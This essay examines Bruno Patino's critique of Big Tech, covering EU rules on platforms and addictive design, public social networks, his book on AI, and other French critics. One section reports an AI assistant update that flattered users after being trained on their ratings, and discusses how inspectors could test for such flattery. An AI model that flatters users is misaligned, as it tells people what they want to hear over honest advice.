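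The US government reacted to the fine much as Patino had feared. Later that December, the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and on four campaigners, including Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Commission published its finding against TikTok about six weeks later. American companies also face legal trouble at home. In Boursorama's *Régulation de la tech* (2026), a European commissioner argues that the same companies and practices are under investigation in both Europe and the United States, and that the United States relies mainly on lawsuits after the fact.

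Patino was too pessimistic if he thought American pressure would stop the Commission from applying the law. He was more accurate about how hard it is to change the ranking, though slow procedure may be as much the cause as politics.

He was right to remind the deputies that the decisions are made in Brussels. Laure Miller, who questioned him as the inquiry's rapporteur, later put forward the French bill on children and social networks. FW.MEDIA's *Protection des mineurs* (2026) reports that the Commission responded with a detailed opinion, the formal objection it can raise to a national draft. The DSA has meanwhile extended beyond social networks. Wery's *ChatGPT est désormais un moteur de recherche au sens du règlement européen* (2026) explains that ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine, so OpenAI also has to assess and reduce its risks.

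### An off switch for addictive features

In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two more laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. These are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). Parliament had called for legislation on addictive design in December 2023 (European Parliament, *Digital Fairness Act*).

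The Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that this applies whether the company designed a feature for that purpose or could reasonably have foreseen the effect. The foreseeability test suits Patino's diagnosis. He thinks addiction follows from the pursuit of advertising revenue, so a regulator shouldn't have to show that anyone intended to cause it.

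The draft also treats a person's decision to keep using a service as a "transactional decision", a consumer-law term usually associated with purchases. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as a clarification of how the existing rules have come to apply. The clarification matters for free services, where users give their time instead of money.

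But an off switch still relies on people using it. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That estimate presumably depends on how many people change the settings. In early 2025 the options being discussed included turning addictive features off by default, according to the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, whose account was carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Turning the features off by default would do far more for the people Patino worries about than an optional switch.

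AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, makes a related criticism when presenting a study of Instagram and TikTok by Laura Wiesböck and colleagues. It says many proposed remedies, such as a "digital detox", ask individuals to change their habits, while the study traces compulsive use to business models and design. Patino also blames business models and design, but the criticism partly applies to him because he considers education the most important remedy.

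The proposal leaves most of the advertising model in place, so platforms could still sell adults' attention to advertisers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban adverts based on profiling when the trader is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, or when the profile draws on sensitive data such as health or religion. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising doesn't contain one.

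Apple, Google and TikTok told the public consultation that existing law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*. The TikTok case partly supports them, since the Commission is already using the DSA against infinite scrolling. But the DSA requires only the largest platforms to assess such risks, and the new rules would cover smaller ones. The new rules are still a proposal on which Parliament and the governments have yet to take positions, and they would apply only a year after entering into force.

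### The data that newcomers don't have

Patino is more worried that none of these rules would produce a serious competitor. He told Reimagining the Internet that early internet enthusiasts, himself included, had failed to foresee the power of accumulated user data. He compares the accumulation of data to the accumulation of capital in the first industrial economies, which governments eventually had to restrain. A company with enough data can learn things from the whole collection that no single record contains.

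A recommendation algorithm predicts what one person will watch partly from what millions of similar people watched. If that person takes their own history to a new service, the service learns their tastes but still lacks the millions of other histories, so individual rights over data don't fix the inequality between companies. Patino accepts that these rights help with privacy, but one person's data is worth very little commercially, and owning it doesn't make it easier for anyone to compete with Facebook. He complained that almost nobody in France was looking at this inequality, because everyone was focused on the relationship between the user and the platform.

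He wants the law to decide whether the data a company has accumulated is a private good that the company keeps, a public good, or a common good that many people may use under shared rules. In practice, he is asking whether another company or an association should have the right to use it. He didn't choose among the three, and he agreed with his interviewer that simply redistributing personal data was impossible.

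The DMA settles his question for search engines. Article 6(11) requires Google to share search and click data with rival search engines on fair terms, after anonymising the personal data. No such duty exists for social feeds. Their data would be much harder to anonymise, because a record of everything someone watched and whom they followed can identify them without a name.

TikTok doesn't fit this theory well. Facebook and YouTube had a decade's lead in data when it entered the market, yet it became popular with much of a generation. Because its videos were short, it got new evidence of a new user's tastes every few seconds and could learn them in one sitting. But ByteDance, its parent company, was already rich, had its own recommendation technology, and spent heavily to attract users. Accumulated data is clearly a barrier to entry, but TikTok's rise suggests that money and existing friendships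 matter at least as much.

### Zuckerman's public networks

Patino takes much of his alternative from Ethan Zuckerman, the American researcher who interviewed him for Reimagining the Internet and used to direct the Center for Civic Media at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Zuckerman argues that social networks aren't bad in themselves, since socialising is good, and that the problem is how they make money. According to Patino, Zuckerman sees two ways to build better ones. People could set up many small networks that exchange messages with one another, or a major organisation, which would have to be a public body, could supply servers and algorithms on a large scale.

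Zuckerman also thinks European countries should now have public digital services, just as they secured frequencies for their own radio and television after the Second World War. Patino told the deputies he shared Zuckerman's conviction that without such services Europe will struggle to impose rules, because the balance of power isn't in its favour.

This claim is only partly convincing. Europe has brought its cases against Meta, X and TikTok without owning an equivalent network, because the companies want access to its market. A European alternative would still help, since users would have somewhere to go if a company threatened to leave. But European ownership wouldn't be enough by Patino's own reasoning. Dailymotion, a French video platform, sells advertising, so it has the same reason as YouTube to keep people watching. The public or non-commercial part of Zuckerman's plan therefore matters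 more than the owner's nationality.

Patino says the French state stands in the way. Officials are happy for public broadcasters to go digital, he told Zuckerman, so long as they stay away from users' data and algorithmic recommendation. He wants the chance to show that a public service can handle such data differently from an advertising company. He has also heard very senior people say that Facebook has won and that a network without three billion users isn't worth building. He traces part of this attitude to Minitel, the French online service of the 1980s, which the postal and telephone administration developed as a technical system, without the media companies.

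Officials have some reason to be cautious. In 1974, *Le Monde* revealed a government plan to link files on citizens through a single identification number, and the scandal led to France's data protection law of 1978. A public network would hold data on what people read, whom they talked to and perhaps how they voted. Patino sees the risk too, and told Zuckerman that centralisation by the state would be no better for the web than centralisation by the platforms. He doubted that either the Commission or the French state was the right institution to design an alternative.

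That leaves some tension between the public heavyweight and the small networks. Patino answers that the heavyweight shouldn't be another Facebook, and gives the example of a group of Dutch public channels that had joined forces to create a simple social messaging service with decentralised rules for its algorithms.

### Cost, scale and European firms

Patino has given no budget for any of this. At a parliamentary hearing on public broadcasting in April 2026, TV5 Monde, the international French-language channel, said that its French grant of €84.2 million was 2.1% of the whole public broadcasting budget, which implies a total of about €4 billion. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was around $72 billion, much of it for AI. Public broadcasting could not afford to copy Facebook, so the case for public networks has to rest on small ones.

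He thinks Arte proves that a small service can work. He told the same hearing that Arte reaches 26.2 million people a week in France, against 51 million for the much larger France Télévisions, according to the Assemblée nationale's transcript, *Commission d’enquête sur la neutralité, le fonctionnement et le financement de l’audiovisuel* (2026). But unlike a documentary, a social network is of little use if your friends aren't on it. Arte's own 36 million social media followers are on networks that other companies own. Small networks would need to connect with the large ones, which the DMA doesn't yet require.

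Public institutions have also struggled to keep even modest experiments going. In April 2022 the EU's data protection supervisor opened EU Voice, a small social network for EU institutions that ran on Mastodon, which is free software. It closed the service two years later, after failing to find another institution to take it over.

Arte would have an interest in the money and in permission to use more data, and its independence could be both an asset and a problem. Patino told the hearing that German public broadcasting rests on the principle of *Staatsferne*, or distance from the state, which Arte's statutes reflect. France and Germany have to agree on every important decision, so neither government could easily take over a network that Arte ran. But needing that agreement would also make Arte slow to respond to a wave of harassment or a broken algorithm. Arcom, the French media regulator,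 has no control over Arte, which answers to its own Franco-German bodies. A public social network would need an outside supervisor, particularly if Patino wants private companies to accept one.

Facebook and YouTube had won over Europeans well before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, let alone the DSA, which undercuts the objection that Europe has no large networks because it regulates too much. Patino blames technology, capital and a lack of will. The DSA also exempts the smallest companies from most of its duties for platforms and keeps the heaviest duties for the largest.

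The complaint is stronger when applied to the laws that come next. The European Policy Centre notes that sensible laws can clash. For example, the AI Act encourages companies to use sensitive data to test their systems for bias, but data protection law may not clearly allow them to use it. The Digital Fairness Act's general ban on manipulative design would apply to every trader with an online interface, whatever its size. A small European network funded by subscriptions would have far fewer lawyers than Meta but the same 12 months to check its design.

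## What does he say about AI, and where does he stand among French critics of Big Tech?

Patino has said much more about AI's effects than about what the law should do. *Le temps de l'obsolescence humaine*, which Grasset published in March 2026, argues that AI assistants have opened a new stage of the digital revolution and brought a new way of making money. His main practical answer so far concerns public media rather than AI companies.

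### Three stages of the digital revolution

The book divides the digital revolution into three stages, which Urteaga sets out in some detail.

| Stage | Starting point | What changes | What Patino thinks suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The World Wide Web, 1989 | Anyone can copy and exchange texts, sounds and images at once | The authority of the institutions that used to produce and distribute knowledge |
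| Propagation | The iPhone, 2007 | People are always connected, and algorithms amplify what they share | Mental health, direct contact between people, public debate |
| Entanglement | ChatGPT, 2022 | Synthetic and authentic material mix in everything people see | The ability to tell what is real |

Patino contrasts all this with the age of print, which gave people fixed texts, named authors, libraries and universities. He sees digital culture as closer to speech, because it is fragmented, unstable and always open to negotiation.

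Patino uses "entanglement" ("imbrication") to describe how platforms and AI systems mix the true and the false so thoroughly that people no longer face them as two separate worlds. He compares the result to a kaleidoscope. One of his examples is Rememory, a service that builds a talking avatar of a dead relative from photographs or recordings. He thinks such avatars make mourning harder and perhaps impossible.

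The book also gives the example of music, saying that more than a quarter of new releases on Spotify are synthetic. The figure looks much like one that Deezer, Spotify's French rival, published about its own service in September 2025, when 28% of daily uploads were fully AI-generated. But Deezer put these tracks' share of listening at about 0.5%. By Patino's reasoning about social networks, the share of listening matters more, because it measures how far the music spreads. Deezer had also labelled the tracks and stopped its algorithm from recommending them, while keeping them available to anyone who looked for them. This is close to what Patino wants social networks to do with insults.

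### From attention to relationship

In what Patino calls the relationship economy, a company profits from personal help with thinking, deciding and behaving, rather than from selling users' time to advertisers. He observes that young people in particular get their news from ChatGPT, study and work with it, and ask its advice on personal and career choices. He argues that the business model pushes assistants to tell people what they want to hear. He thinks each company wants people to choose its service over its rivals', and that it helps if users feel somebody cares about their happiness, though friendship isn't the company's goal.

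Training can produce this result, because developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that limited flattery.

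The episode supports Patino's description, but it fits less well with his view that the business model is to blame. A public broadcaster that trained an assistant on its viewers' ratings could run into the same problem. Patino also used to say that Facebook could have avoided its troubles by charging a subscription. But ChatGPT has sold subscriptions since 2023, and its flattery appeared before it began testing adverts in 2026. Subscriptions can also encourage flattery, because subscribers who feel understood are more likely to renew.

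The book treats AI assistants as a response to loneliness that earlier technology helped create. In *Pour Bruno Patino, « les IA nous isolent en nous accompagnant »* (Nicolle, 2026), Patino says that AIs isolate people by constantly keeping them company. The evidence for this is weak. He cites a 2024 Harvard survey in which 24% of Americans aged 18 to 29 reported serious loneliness, but the same survey found a higher rate (29%) among people aged 30 to 44, who are not the heaviest users of ChatGPT. In a four-week experiment that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI in 2025, the participants who used ChatGPT most were also the loneliest at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply talk to it more.

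Reviewers have praised the book. Urteaga finds it insightful, calls it indispensable and raises no objection. Atlantico published Rémy Dumoulin's review under a headline describing it as an intelligent essay. Patino says he doesn't claim that people have become stupid, though his titles (goldfish, storm, submersion, obsolescence) suggest a low opinion of what has become of the public. His argument about assistants doesn't require people to be stupid, because intelligent people also enjoy being agreed with.

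### What would a regulator look at?

Social media feeds and AI assistants need different rules. On a social network, the posts exist before the algorithm ranks them, so a regulator can compare the ranked feed with a chronological one. An assistant composes each answer for one person, so there is no unranked version to compare it with. Two people who ask the same question may get different advice, and neither sees what the other got.

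The postman comparison also stops working for AI assistants. The company behind an assistant can't claim to be delivering other people's letters, since its own software writes the answers. This makes it easier to say who is responsible. But the harm is harder to notice, because other people can see and report a hateful post but usually don't see bad advice given in private.

Inspectors could still test for flattery without reading anybody's conversations. They could, for example, write 100 pairs of questions about whether to leave a job, with the same facts in both questions but one user keen to leave and the other keen to stay. If the assistant told each user to do what they already wanted in 60 of the pairs, its advice would have followed the user's preference 60% of the time. The inspectors could repeat the test after every update, and it would take hours rather than weeks. They would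 miss effects that build up over months as an assistant stores more about a person.

Labelling, the usual remedy for synthetic material, helps when real and invented content are mixed, because viewers learn that a video is fake. It would do little for someone who asks ChatGPT whether to get divorced, because that person already knows they are talking to a machine.

Algorithmic pluralism would also have to change. People can already choose among several AI assistants, but moving to a new one can mean losing everything the old one stored about them. The nearest equivalent to Patino's portable photo album would be a portable memory, which he hasn't proposed.

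### What has he actually proposed?

Patino gave his fullest answer to parliament on 7 April 2026, in the last minutes of the hearing on public broadcasting. The inquiry's chairman, Jérémie Patrier-Leitus, had read the new book and asked whether television had a future. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 61* (2026), Patino replied that AI would increasingly enclose people in almost ("presque") an individual bubble, where each person is in dialogue. He distinguished this from the older idea of the filter bubble. He said the media, and public media above all, therefore have to rebuild common ground ("recréer du commun") by building networks of creators with different points of view and by investing in technology.

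He also had a practical worry, which was that broadcasters will now need AI assistants to suggest their programmes. Once they only had to transmit them, but later they had to make them available online and then get platforms to suggest them. The average viewer of Arte's scheduled channel is about 67, compared with about 52 on its own platform and 31 on its social media channels. Its youngest audience already reaches it through companies it doesn't control, and assistants will add more such companies.

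All this is reasonable, but he was defending public broadcasting to an inquiry into its funding. And rebuilding common ground is a job for Arte, so it doesn't settle what OpenAI or Google should be required to do.

His television appearances don't fill the gap. In June, he joined a debate on the dangers of AI prompted by an encyclical from Pope Leo XIV (Public Sénat, *Sens public du 11 juin 2026*, 2026). Another guest was the liberal philosopher Gaspard Koenig, who has long argued that people should own their personal data and be able to sell it, an approach Patino had already rejected for social networks. Public Sénat's *Bruno Patino, penser l'Intelligence artificielle* (2026), which introduces his September interview, asks why it is urgent to "sacraliser le cerveau humain". The phrase is the channel's, and it would need a much more precise definition before a court could apply it.

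Patino has taken no detailed position on the AI Act. He didn't mention the Act or rules on training data, copyright or labelling at the April hearing, and Urteaga reports no proposals on any of these from the book. The Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, has been in force since August 2024. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or, for some products, August 2028.

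### The other French critics

Most French critics of Big Tech would accept much of Patino's diagnosis. They disagree more about the remedy and who should apply it.

| Critic | Main cause | Remedy | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno Patino | Advertising-funded business models | Accountability for effects, choice of algorithms, public networks | The EU and public institutions |
| Éric Sadin, philosopher | Machines that take over thinking and creating | Refusal | Citizens and threatened professions |
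| Dominique Boullier, sociologist | Speed, driven by finance and advertising | Slower sharing | Lawmakers |
| Anne Alombert, philosopher | Industrial technologies that standardise thought | Different tools, chosen and run by their users | Public bodies, designers and citizens |
| Antonio Casilli, sociologist | Companies' appetite for data and cheap labour | Rights and income for the people who supply them | Workers, unions and the state |
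| Giuliano da Empoli, essayist | Politicians who gave way to the tech companies | Enforcement of existing EU law | European leaders |
| La Quadrature du Net, campaign group | Surveillance by companies and states | Data protection and interoperability | Users and courts |
| Dominique Cardon, sociologist | Users' own habits as well as algorithms | Public understanding of how algorithms work | Users and researchers |

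Sadin is the furthest from Patino. Libération (2025) notes that some see him as a prophet of doom and others as a remarkably far-sighted whistleblower. In L'Échappée's *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025), he calls regulation a "grande illusion" and argues for "un luddisme de notre temps", a reference to the English workers who broke machines in the 1810s. In Perfil's *Éric Sadin* (2026), he says that nobody can be an anti-capitalist, or refuse to fly, and then use ChatGPT or Claude. He also expects AI to destroy service jobs without creating replacements, and he thinks learning to write is essential to learning to think.

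Patino has always resisted this kind of argument. Le Nouvel Esprit Public described him in 2022 as an opponent of technological determinism, the belief that a technology dictates what society becomes. But the new book brings him closer to Sadin. He now thinks AI could change human nature, and his title recalls *L'Obsolescence de l'homme*, the French title of a 1956 book by Günther Anders, a German philosopher deeply pessimistic about machines. Patino sees a greater danger than he did in 2022 but has not proposed stronger rules, and a yearly risk assessment seems a modest response to a threat to human nature.

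Alombert's work points to a different weakness in Patino's argument. In *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (La Grande Conversation, 2026), she asks what today's technologies do to individual and collective minds, and says that philosophy began with this sort of question as alphabetic writing was spreading. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky to argue that writing systems change how people think as well as carrying ready-made messages. On this view, an AI assistant that did everyone's writing would affect their minds even if a charity ran it. Patino half accepts this when he describes what print did to culture, so it is odd that he puts so much of the blame on advertising. The two favour similar remedies. Alombert has also supported algorithmic pluralism, and she often cites Tournesol, the video-rating project that the EGI mentioned in its proposal.

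Boullier is probably the nearest to Patino. In *Comment sortir de l'emprise des réseaux sociaux* (2020), he proposed slowing the spread of messages, for instance by limiting how often people can post and share in a day. Like Patino, he would regulate circulation before content, but his rule is simpler to check, since counting shares is easier than measuring harm. It would also treat a hospital's warning and a rumour alike. In *La domination par l'IA* (2026), Marshall reviews Boullier's more recent *Déshumanités numériques* and lists deregulated finance, along with the attention economy, among the forces that worry Boullier. This account fits AI assistants better than Patino's older one, because investors have paid for much of their growth. Marshall adds that language models made further leaps in the ten months after the book came out, which supports Boullier's point that societies can't keep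 up.

Casilli's *En attendant les robots* (2019) argues that supposedly automatic systems depend on large numbers of poorly paid people who label data and moderate posts. These workers hardly figure in Patino's account, which is mostly about users. Casilli is also wary of leaving the problem to individuals. He has compared telling parents to keep children away from screens with telling them to sort their rubbish, which is useful but not enough. The same objection applies to Sadin's boycott and, to some extent, to Patino's faith in education.

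Da Empoli, an Italian-Swiss writer and former adviser to the Italian prime minister Matteo Renzi, blames politicians. In *L'heure des prédateurs* (2025) he compares them with the Aztec ruler Moctezuma, who hesitated when the conquistadors arrived. He wants Europe to apply the laws it already has. The Commission's case against TikTok suggests that those laws can cover a product's design, so for addictive features he may be right that enforcement matters more than new legislation. Enforcing existing laws wouldn't bring about algorithmic pluralism, though.

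In 2018 La Quadrature du Net filed complaints against the largest American tech companies on behalf of about 12,000 people, and one complaint led Luxembourg's data protection authority to fine Amazon €746 million in 2021. The group agrees with Patino on interoperability. But it campaigns just as hard against surveillance by the French state, including the algorithm that the family benefits office uses to decide whom to investigate, so it would be hard to persuade it to support a public social network that held users' data.

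Patino cites Cardon for a more favourable view of social networks. In his early work, Cardon stressed how many people the internet had allowed to speak in public, and he has argued that people's choice of friends shapes what they see more than Facebook's algorithm does. In *À quoi rêvent les algorithmes* (2015), he asks readers to understand the different ways algorithms rank things, so that they can take back control when they want to. This usefully corrects the idea that users are helpless. However, Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed whom people followed, so choice and ranking are harder to separate than Cardon's argument suggests.

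Patino is less unusual among these critics than he first appears. Casilli and La Quadrature du Net also attack business models, and Marshall calls Boullier a critical technophile, which is how Patino might describe himself. But Patino is the only one of them who runs a broadcaster. He knows what it is like to depend on YouTube for viewers, and he could try a different recommendation algorithm or assistant at Arte without waiting for the EU to act.
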